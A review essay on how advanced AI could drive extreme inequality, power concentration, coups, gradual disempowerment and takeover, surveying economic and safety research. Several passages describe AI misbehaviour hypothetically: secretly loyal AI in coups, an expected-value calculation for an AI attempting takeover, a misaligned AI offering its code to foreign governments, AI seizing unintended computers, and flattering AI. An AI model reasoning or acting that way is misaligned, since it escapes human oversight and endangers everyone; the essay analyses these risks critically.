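In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100 per cent. He argues that accumulation alone could take it there only if new machines kept earning enough to attract investors, however many machines already existed. Rapid progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value every year and savers want a 3 per cent return on top, it has to earn 33 per cent of its value a year. Once new machines earn less than that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income.

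The difference matters a great deal to people who own little. Suppose everyone earned the same wage and the poorer half owned 1 per cent of all capital. If the capital share were 33 per cent, that half would receive about 34 per cent of all income. At 80 per cent it would receive about 11 per cent, and at 100 per cent only 1 per cent. Albrecht's objection therefore implies a much less extreme outcome, but still a drastic change.

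Albrecht is less convincing when he says that labour would become worthless if machines could substitute for it perfectly. As Restrepo's analysis shows, a person's work would still be worth what it costs to have a robot do it, which might be a lot or very little.

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital income. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means that machines have to earn 10 per cent before tax. Investors then build fewer machines, so workers have less to work with and earn lower wages. This is a serious problem during a transition in which most people still live on wages. It matters less at the end point Trammell and Patel describe, where people earn so little from work that they would gain far more from the redistributed money than they lost in pay. Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments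 could tax consumption or land instead.

Other critics expect people to keep paying for human work. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that customers will still prefer human-made work and human company even if AI can do every job. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that this objection is stronger than most economic models allow. Once machines have given everyone more clothes, food and cars than they can use, extra goods of this kind are worth almost nothing, but people still value a concert by a human singer. Even a mild taste for human performers could then push labour's share of income towards 100 per cent.

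Trammell expects the taste for human work to slow the fall in the labour share but not to reverse it, because inventors keep finding new things for people to want. In his example, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and would spend nearly everything on songs, but people now spend their money on cars and smartphones. Human performances also take up time that people could spend on something machines do better. People invented the new goods in his examples and mostly helped to make them, so the comparison with advanced AI is suggestive at best. And if spending on human work went mainly to a few famous singers and athletes, most people would still earn very little.

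A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay raised the more worrying possibility that AI systems will end up owning the capital themselves, because they will understand new kinds of investment better than any human owner. Even today's rich would then lose their economic position.

### A few companies and their governments

Trammell and Patel are concerned with owners in general. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how a handful of AI companies could come to control much of the economy, an outcome he treats as unlikely but catastrophic.

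The process starts with governments that want to beat their rivals and badly need economic growth. They exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and privacy. They also help to finance the companies, favour a few of them and protect them from spies, until the industry and the security services are hard to tell apart. Carvalho calls this partnership "the AI complex". He cites Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025.

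With government backing, these companies can borrow cheaply and buy up power stations, chip makers and the businesses that use their AI. They can also take profits from businesses they don't own. Suppose an accountancy firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. Once the staff are gone, the AI company can raise its price to $9 million, and the firm will pay because rehiring everyone would cost more. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An AI company could also threaten to cut off a customer, or a whole country, which would be like most of its workforce going on strike.

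This scenario depends on customers having no alternative supplier. If a rival offers the accountancy firm nearly the same service for $2 million, the price rise fails, a possibility Carvalho takes seriously. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that matched the leading American ones, reportedly after spending only $5.58 million on training. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the firm's $2 million bill would drop to about $150,000 within a year.

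Carvalho answers that the most advanced systems might still need enormous computing power, that governments might restrict open models for security reasons, and that the profits might go to companies that build popular services on top of cheap AI, much as Google and Amazon profited from the internet. The evidence on prices counts against a permanent monopoly on any fixed level of ability, but a monopoly on the newest and best systems could still be valuable.

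Cheap AI also wouldn't provide an income to people who own nothing. If anyone can run a good model, more of the income goes to the owners of whatever it needs, such as chips, electricity, robots and land. Trammell and Patel note that inventors have usually kept little of the profit from new technologies. Railways, for instance, enriched the people who traded goods more than the people who built the trains. Competition could therefore prevent the concentration of power in a few firms that Carvalho describes without preventing inequality between owners and everyone else.

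Foreign ownership creates another problem for countries that import AI. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models an economy in which AI owners collect a licence fee worth about an eighth of output, which could rise to a quarter or even approach half. When the owners live in the country, a wealth tax cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15. When they live abroad, a wealth tax on residents can't reach the fee, and foreigners gradually acquire most of the country's capital. The simulation's assumptions could be wrong, but its results show why a remedy that suits the United States might fail in Britain.

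### Whether owners need customers

Companies can't sell to people who have no money, so owners may have a reason to keep most people from becoming poor. In *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2024) tests whether they would do so, using a model in which many owners lose when most people become poor.

People in the model buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities. Each good has one owner with a modern factory that produces it cheaply. The factory needs a fixed number of skilled staff, so it is profitable only if it has many customers. When AI takes over the skilled work, the middle class loses its extra income, and all workers live on the same basic wage. Owners who make necessities keep all their customers and no longer have to pay skilled staff, while owners who sold to the middle class go out of business.

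Suppose the basic wage is $10 a day, and every good costs $1, half of it profit. Each worker buys the first ten goods, and the owners together make $5 in profit from each worker. The owner who makes the thirteenth good has no customers. A 50 per cent tax on profits, paid out to workers as a basic income, would raise a worker's income to about $13.30 and give that owner customers. But the owners as a group would keep only about $3.30 per worker.

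A single powerful owner might therefore support a basic income, or try to block AI if the government couldn't raise enough tax. But when many owners lobby the government in the model, there is no basic income, because a dollar given to workers never produces more than a dollar of extra profit. Total profits also rise after AI, even though mass consumption collapses and many owners lose everything. The need for customers is thus a weak safeguard. Owners might still lobby to keep the middle class if they valued staying in business for its own sake.

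In Saint-Paul's model, workers keep their basic wage because AI replaces only skilled labour. The model therefore describes an economy in which AI has taken over office work but people still do the manual jobs. It shows that such a collapse is consistent with economic theory, but not how likely it is.

### Employment evidence in 2026

In June 2026 it was still unclear whether AI was displacing workers across the economy, and Wossnig described the evidence as mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment into double digits within a few years. Amazon, Meta and UPS announced layoffs at a time of record AI spending.

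Layoffs like these are weak evidence that machines are replacing people. A company may cut staff to pay for data centres, or for reasons unrelated to AI, and the people it lays off may find work elsewhere.

Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a fall in labour's share of income the "surefire marker" that companies are adopting AI agents. This measure is closer to what the theory is about, but the American labour share was already falling before AI agents existed. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share has recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming, though it is lower and steadier across the whole economy. Wossnig cites research that attributes much of capital's gain to housing and to companies charging higher prices, neither of which requires machines to replace workers.

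Even perfect data on jobs and wages would only weakly test a claim about full automation. As long as some essential work still needs people, better machines can make those people more valuable. In a talk summarised in *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects that wages will probably benefit until automation passes some threshold, and then collapse suddenly. If he is right, rising wages today would be no evidence that they will keep rising. A fall in office jobs would not show that the threshold is near either, since earlier machines also eliminated whole occupations while people found work in others.

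## From extreme inequality to collapse or extinction

A small share of a much larger economy can still be enough to live well on, so extreme inequality doesn't kill anyone by itself. Anyone who argues that it would lead to mass death has to explain why most people would have too little to live on. Either whoever controls the wealth refuses to share it, or people and machines compete for something neither can make more of.

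### The cost of keeping everyone alive

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, in 2021 prices and adjusted for each country's cost of living. If nobody had any other income, keeping 8.3 billion people at that line would cost about $9.1 trillion a year. That is about 5 per cent of world output, which is roughly $180 trillion on the same measure. In an economy ten times larger with the same population, it would be 0.5 per cent, and even $30 a day for everyone would take only 5 per cent.

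A world able to automate all work could therefore easily afford to keep everyone alive, but it might not choose to. About 800 million people live below the poverty line today. If they are $1 a day short on average (an illustrative figure), closing the gap would take about $300 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of world output. The gap remains partly because it is hard to get money to people in war zones and badly governed countries, and partly because those who could pay have other priorities.

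The estimate assumes that food and shelter keep their present prices relative to other goods, which might not hold if machines needed the same land and energy. In the tenfold economy, necessities would have to cost ten times as much to take up 5 per cent of output again, and 200 times as much to take up all of it. Farms and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres. Solar panels on that land, at a modest 10 watts per square metre, would supply about 24 times as much energy as the world now uses. An economy ten times the size of today's could leave most farmland alone, but one a thousand times larger might not.

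### When elites need nobody

Carvalho's worst scenario doesn't require any company to monopolise AI. In his account, the rich and powerful depended on ordinary people, and this was largely why ordinary people gained schools, pensions and votes. Nineteenth-century European elites shared power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered their lives and factories. If machines did the work and policed the streets, strikes would achieve nothing and riots would frighten elites much less. Elites would then have no material reason to keep paying for schools and pensions.

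Carvalho also expects them to lose touch with everyone else. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and it pays tax at almost every step. If the factory switches to making robots that farm the family's land and run its house, the family no longer sells anything or hires anyone, so a government that taxes transactions has none to tax. Even a feudal lord lived among his peasants and owed them protection, whereas the robot owners might never meet an outsider. The scenario ends with robots serving a tiny elite after the rest of humanity has died out.

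Carvalho presents this as a worst case, and the last step is much weaker than the earlier ones, because having no use for people isn't a reason to kill them. He suggests that elites might see no point in the masses once machines can provide the same services with less energy, but that would matter only to an elite that badly wanted the energy for something else. Neglect is easier to imagine than extermination, and it could still kill billions. Neither would cause human extinction, because the elites are human too. The survivors might keep a civilisation going for as long as their machines worked, and whether their future counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on what they did with it.

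Some writers call the underlying problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. A government funded by an oil field has less reason to educate its citizens, or listen to them, than one that taxes their wages. A government funded by taxes on AI would be in a similar position. It would also have less reason to change course, because AI doesn't run out as oil does.

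Oil states vary a great deal, however. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that rulers with oil money provide welfare when they have reason to fear a revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

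Oman shows that a government can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need. But if it does so because it fears revolt, better surveillance and machine police could remove that fear. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that unrest then declines. He also thinks that AI-made virtual worlds could keep people too absorbed to protest.

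### Votes, gifts and shares

Norway is the most encouraging oil state. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and the country is among the richest and happiest in the world. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. One study found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

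Citizens of democracies could do something similar with AI by securing an income while they still have votes and their work still gives them economic leverage. *Position* makes this argument for passing AI taxes early. Voters have previously supported people who don't work. Rich countries spend around 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, although pensioners vote in large numbers and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

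A law passed today protects people later only if later governments obey it. Carvalho points out that people who hope for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, are assuming that democracy will survive. Democracy in one country also doesn't protect people who can't vote there. A voter in Kenya, for example, has no say over how the United States taxes its AI companies.

Generosity could protect people who have no vote. Donor governments gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. The same share of world output in the tenfold economy would cover about two thirds of the cost of keeping everyone at the poverty line, even if only the owners had any income. Owners who received a tenth of the world's income could cover the full cost with 5 per cent of what they received, even if the other owners gave nothing. For everyone else to starve, nearly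 all owners would have to be indifferent, or the indifferent ones would have to stop the others from helping. This arithmetic is the best reason to doubt that inequality alone would lead to mass death.

Shared ownership would make people less dependent on goodwill. If a fund belonging to everyone held 5 per cent of all capital in the tenfold economy, where capital received nearly all the income, it could pay each person about $11,000 a year, ten times the poverty line. But courts and police would still have to protect the fund from people who wanted to take it, and its owners would have little leverage of their own.

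### A collapse in human skill

Forecasts usually compare AI with a fixed level of human ability. Carvalho warns that human ability could fall, which would make people replaceable sooner. He describes four ways in which a small loss of skill could lead to a larger one:

- Students stop learning a skill when AI outperforms most people at it. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode went from matching the median entrant in programming contests to beating 85 per cent of them, which might discourage a teenager from learning to code.
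- Practice at one task helps with others. An economist who leaves all the mathematics to AI may become worse at having ideas.
- People learn from those around them, so when some stop studying, their friends and colleagues learn less too.
- Where many adults have no work, children see fewer examples of punctuality and persistence.

In each case, employers respond to weaker workers by automating more, which weakens the reasons to learn still further.

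Societies have lost skills before, as when literacy fell sharply in Europe after the fall of the Western Roman Empire. The closest precedent Carvalho gives is colonialism, which left many indigenous societies unable to keep up their old ways of living or to join the new economy. But colonial governments took land and children by force, which using AI does not require. Carvalho also acknowledges that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medicine and programming. The loops he describes depend on people learning only what employers will pay for, but many people study music or chess without expecting to earn a living from it.

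In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) note that colonial rulers needed people to work for them, while an automated economy might need only a poor country's land and minerals, so the outcome could be worse than the colonial comparison suggests. They expect exclusion to begin before full automation. For example, a street trader with no digital records can't get a loan from an AI-run lender, so her business produces even fewer records, and the next lender turns her down too. They consider total irrelevance less plausible than a middle course in which today's inequalities grow steadily worse.

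A loss of skill would make people more dependent on the machines and their owners, but it would not kill anyone while the machines kept working and the owners kept sharing what the machines produced. It could also be reversed, as Europe's loss of literacy eventually was, though that took centuries.

### Coups with obedient machines

A small group might seize power deliberately instead of waiting for everyone else to lose it. Coups normally need the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. With machines that always obeyed orders, the plotters would not have needed those soldiers to cooperate.

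In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could equip the armed forces with AI loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the systems they help to build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

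The plotters would have to keep this advantage to themselves. An army could make this harder by buying AI from several suppliers, testing it for hidden loyalties and insisting on systems that refuse illegal orders. A coup would also normally capture only one country, and other countries would have their own AI and nuclear weapons. To disempower humanity, the new rulers would also need a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world.

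If a small group ruled the world with obedient machines, its rule could last much longer than past dictatorships, which have often ended when soldiers changed sides, a foreign army invaded or the dictator died. The machines would not change sides, and there would be no foreign army to invade. A ruler's death would still be dangerous for the regime unless the machines enforced the succession. The likely result is permanent disempowerment for nearly everyone rather than extinction, because rulers who want subjects have no reason to kill them all. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would have to trust their AI with few people to help them check it, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself.

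### Losing influence without a villain

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People can steer them by voting or going on strike, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people to run. Shops stock what people want because people have wages to spend. A government that mistreats everyone runs short of taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology that kills its followers dies out.

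Competition could remove this dependence one decision at a time. A company that requires human approval for every purchase may lose business to a faster rival, and a government that keeps its human officials may fear falling behind its neighbours. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win by being cheaper, even if their work reflected human values less well.

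Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI to pay everyone a basic income, may only shift the problem. People would then rely on the state for food, while the state would no longer need their taxes. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that politics could then become a fight over a fixed pot of money. Governments facing millions of unemployed activists might restrict protest just to keep functioning.

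Duvenaud expects people to live well at first, perhaps for a long time. The danger comes when the machine economy grows so large that land or energy is scarce again. A family's acre could then support millions of virtual beings, and keeping it for a few humans might look "criminally decadent". Unlike Carvalho's scenario, this one threatens the owners too, so it could end in extinction. But the machine economy would have to reach those limits, and people's property rights would then have to fail.

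In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if it does, governments can tax those wages. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and these leaders would be few enough to make a deal with each other. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

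Duvenaud replies that ownership has failed to protect elites before. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose influence, but the aristocrats lost it to other people and ended up only a little poorer. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't live off a small share of the wealth forever.

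Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 companies and several rival blocs sell AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve its users' interests either. People who let it act freely get ahead, and adopt beliefs that justify giving it that freedom. They prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. More careful people use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy. This version depends on AI remaining slightly misaligned for years. Davidson instead expects that AI working on alignment would either fix the problem or turn out to be seriously misaligned.

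In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, from sociology. He argues that gradual scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow them down, such as people noticing what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but expect companies to lobby against it and AI-equipped governments to contain it. Neither side can show whether resistance would be stronger than the forces opposing it.

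A slow process also gives people many chances to regain their influence before the loss becomes permanent, though rising living standards could keep them from noticing that they need to. The current arguments that the gradual route would permanently disempower most people are stronger than the arguments that it would cause extinction.

### Revolt and state breakdown

Inequality could also destroy the society that produced it. Peter Turchin, who studies why states break down, argues that poverty rarely causes a revolution unless the poor have leaders, often educated people who expected to join the elite but couldn't. He thinks AI could create many such people by automating professional work. Lawyers have led many revolutions, and their number in the United States had already risen from 1.5 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 4 in 2010.

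Turchin expects a dangerous decade or so, after which people learn to work with the machines. Some conditions for revolt are missing. He agrees that the number of young adults, the group most likely to rebel, is now falling in the United States. Jack Goldstone, another scholar of revolutions, has said that his earlier work understated the role of ideology, and that people take great risks only when they believe in a better future. Turchin's theory also draws on states whose soldiers could change sides.

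Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, put inequality and collapse into a mathematical model. It divides people into commoners, who do all the work, and elites, who live off them. With C for the number of commoners and N for natural resources, the two central equations are:

Change in nature = γN(λ − N) − δCN

Change in wealth = δCN − commoners' consumption − elites' consumption

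Nature regrows at a rate set by γ, up to a maximum of λ, and commoners turn it into wealth at a rate set by δ. Two more equations track the number of commoners and elites, whose death rates rise when wealth runs low. Society can collapse because people exhaust nature, or because elites take so much that the commoners starve and nobody is left to produce wealth.

The paper drew criticism from opposite political sides. *HANDY Not So Dandy*, a hostile blog post, objects to reducing complex social ideas to a couple of arbitrary numbers. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) says that a model meant to apply to all times and places obscures more than it explains. NASA denied reports that credited it with the study, saying it had not solicited, directed or reviewed the work. Motesharrei and colleagues offer the model for thought experiments, not as a description of any real society.

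Full automation would also change the model's result. If robots did the work, their number would replace C in both equations, and wealth would no longer fall when commoners died. In the original model, elites who starve their workers eventually starve too, but that holds only while elites still need workers.

Revolt is likewise most plausible while people can still stop the economy or win over the army. In Carvalho's model, elites would still have reason to compromise during that period. A revolution then could kill millions and bring down governments, but history suggests that survivors would rebuild. Motesharrei and colleagues cite an estimate that the Maya population fell by 90 to 99 per cent after the year 800. Maya kings and the Long Count calendar disappeared, yet millions of Maya people live in the region today.

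## How the three pathways could feed one another

Each of the three scenarios could make the others more likely, even if it did not itself cause a catastrophe. For example, a government struggling with mass unemployment and riots has less attention for arms control or for the systems that AI companies are testing.

### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how AI could cause one. His argument has three claims:

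- Harms: AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, job losses and the spread of biological weapons.
- Interaction: the harms make one another much worse.
- Catastrophe: the combined damage is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

Bales assumes that no government or company is strong enough to defy the rest of the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, at least with help from AI tools, and that no AI agent has a limitless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. These assumptions rule out the usual takeover story. They describe only the starting point, though, and a polycrisis could later overturn them, for example by letting one group gain overwhelming power.

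Bales supports the claim about interaction by describing four ways AI could weaken a society's ability to deal with problems of any kind. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Frequent emergencies could exhaust officials, hospitals and budgets, as Covid did in Britain. Rich people could buy protection from the harm and lose interest in preventing it. Disinformation could stop people agreeing on what the problems are.

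Exhaustion could set in quite suddenly. Suppose a government deals with major emergencies one at a time and can resolve six a year on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, emergencies strike at random. If an average of three strike each year, each takes an average of four months to resolve, including the wait. At five and a half a year, each takes two years, and at six the backlog grows without limit. Real governments can hire more staff and handle several problems at once, so the threshold would be less sharp.

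Bales sees three ways a polycrisis could become existential. Power could concentrate in a few hands and stay there. Competition could push people to leave most decisions to AI, which might pursue measurable targets such as economic output at the expense of human wellbeing. Or a misaligned AI could take over a society too weak to resist.

Bales compares his method to NASA's practice of asking how a mission could fail, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. But a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other harms, and AI might help people who defend computers more than people who attack them. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse therefore applies here too, although Bales is open about the selection. His claims about the harms and how they interact are plausible, but he accepts that the step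 to existential catastrophe is speculative.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a risk decisive if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, often from many AI systems, which weaken society until another shock causes irreversible collapse.

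Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid showed. Covid is good evidence that a local problem can spread worldwide, but the same connections also helped to distribute vaccines. Sienicki and Sienicki would ask for an argument that the chances of recovery disappear permanently, and the 2040 story doesn't include one.

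The two kinds of risk should have different warning signs. If AI is creating accumulative risk, societies should become more fragile as they adopt it, so that blackouts or market crashes of a given size last longer and spread to more sectors. Signs of decisive risk would include sudden jumps in one system's abilities, a widening lead over its rivals and attempts to escape oversight, possibly while the rest of society looked healthy. Finding one set of signs wouldn't rule out the other risk, and a fragile society would be easier for an AI to take over.

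Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring for critical thresholds and testing the accumulative hypothesis with simulations, but does not say where the thresholds lie. The evidence would also be hard to gather because, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, harm can accumulate without any single event clearly breaking a rule. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, like the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of separate bodies that watch for trouble in each sector, as financial regulators do.

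### The race between states

Competition between countries could worsen all three scenarios at once. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. A country could lose the race, provoke a war, or build a system that nobody can control.

Racing leaves less time for safety research. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next. Safety tests also become much less useful, because finding a danger helps only if the developer is willing to stop. And countries that race have reason to keep their work secret, which makes public debate harder.

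The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them makes a terrible mistake. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. There is then a 65 per cent chance that at least one releases it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

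A race would also push armies to automate faster and leave diplomats less time to agree on limits. Governments would have more reason to favour a few large AI companies, as Carvalho fears. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

People who favour racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that an authoritarian government could use that advantage to dominate the world, and that some rival will try to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that safety is a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of that lead to work on alignment. Supporters also argue that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to align them.

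Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. It assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States finished, and that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. A US monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the dispute as a game between two countries. The table shows how good each outcome is for one country, first according to supporters of racing and then after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections.

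| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

With the original figures, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, though both would do better if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone, because rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and the value of both racing, because of the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their figures, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races.

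Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing therefore depends on whether restraint can influence the rival. Racing is worth 1 if it would certainly make the rival race too. Holding back is worth more than 1 if there is a more than one in three chance that the rival would then hold back as well. They intend the figures only to rank the outcomes, so the one in three shouldn't be taken literally. They also note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

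It isn't clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no public signs that it is trying to get there first, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could start one.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. This is more encouraging than no talks, but the United States and the Soviet Union also held talks while they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

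### Automated armies and takeover

An AI trying to take control would normally have to build or capture weapons, but one that already ran an army would have them. Bales argues that when a few people hold most of the power, the AI systems working for them also start with a lot of it. He mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in South America. A few rulers there held most of the power, so a single strike could capture much of it. An army that depended on one AI system would have the same weakness.

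Better odds could also lead an AI that cares only moderately about power to attempt a takeover. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, its present position at 20 and a failed attempt at 0. Trying is then its better option only if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If control of an automated army raised that chance from 10 to 40 per cent, the AI would do better to attempt a takeover, even with the same goals.

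The Hugging Face incident showed that AI systems can capture computers that people never meant them to control. A military network should be much better guarded, and capturing one wouldn't give an AI the chip factories and power stations it needs to survive, unless machines already ran those too.

A misaligned AI could also exploit rivalry between countries. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send copies of its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", promising to help them dominate the world. Most governments would presumably be suspicious, but one losing a war might accept.

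### Mass unemployment as a danger and a brake

Mass unemployment could make people angry enough to stop the development of dangerous AI. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that rapid job losses could unite workers in many countries behind a ban on advanced AI research. Slow losses would be less likely to unite them, because workers might blame themselves and governments could calm them with small concessions.

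Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that campaigners for a ban might have to let automation hurt people, or even speed automation up, and oppose policies that would reduce the harm. A basic income, for example, would protect people from poverty but weaken the movement.

They acknowledge that unemployment could also increase the danger. Some skilled people who lost their jobs might use AI to commit atrocities. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, which would make an international ban harder to agree on. Instability and tension between countries could raise the risk of nuclear war. Campaigners would therefore need enough unemployment to build a movement but not so much that society broke down, and they would have little control over how much there was.

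AI might also become dangerous before it replaces enough workers to provoke a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies have to sell useful products to keep attracting investment, so widespread automation should come first. Evidence from 2026 weakens this reply, because AI showed signs of speeding up research at Anthropic while its effect on employment across the economy was still unclear.

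### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

In the takeover scenario, no human controls the most powerful AI. In the harshest forms of the inequality scenario, a few people control it and everyone else is at their mercy. The two can't happen at the same time, although a small group could use AI to take power and later lose control of it. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of a takeover but gives more power to the people it obeys.

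*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. A would-be dictator couldn't carry out a long plan with an AI that kept pursuing its own goals. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals, but a corrigible AI would also accept terrible goals from whoever controlled it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users often get round the refusals, and anyone able to retrain a model can remove them.

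Suppose, with invented figures, that developers have a 60 per cent chance of being able to control the first superintelligence. If they can, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone uses it to take over the world. If they can't, there is a 25 per cent chance that the AI takes over. The total risk is 16 per cent, with 6 points from people and 10 from the AI. Research that raised the chance of control to 90 per cent would cut the total to 11.5 per cent, but the risk from people would rise to 9 points.

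If the chance of misuse were 30 per cent instead of 10, the same research would raise the total from 28 to 29.5 per cent. The research might still be worth doing, because a dictator would probably leave more people alive than a misaligned superintelligence would.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is inevitable. An AI that served everyone's interests would refuse to help a dictator. An AI with fixed goals would be harder to misuse than one that followed its controllers' changing wishes, but it would also be harder to correct if those goals were wrong. Partial success could be the worst result if it produced an AI obedient enough to carry out a catastrophic order but too unreliable to stay under control.

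Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, involves a similar trade-off. It helps independent researchers study the model and makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise AI, but it also lets anyone retrain the model for harmful purposes.

Efforts to prevent a takeover could also make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that countries that relied on threats of sabotage to slow each other's AI projects would be left with only the threat of missile strikes if those projects became too secure to hack or sabotage.

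Some measures should reduce both misalignment and misuse without making AI more obedient to any particular person. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the AI race, having outsiders assess AI systems before release, and making it clear who is liable for the harm those systems cause.

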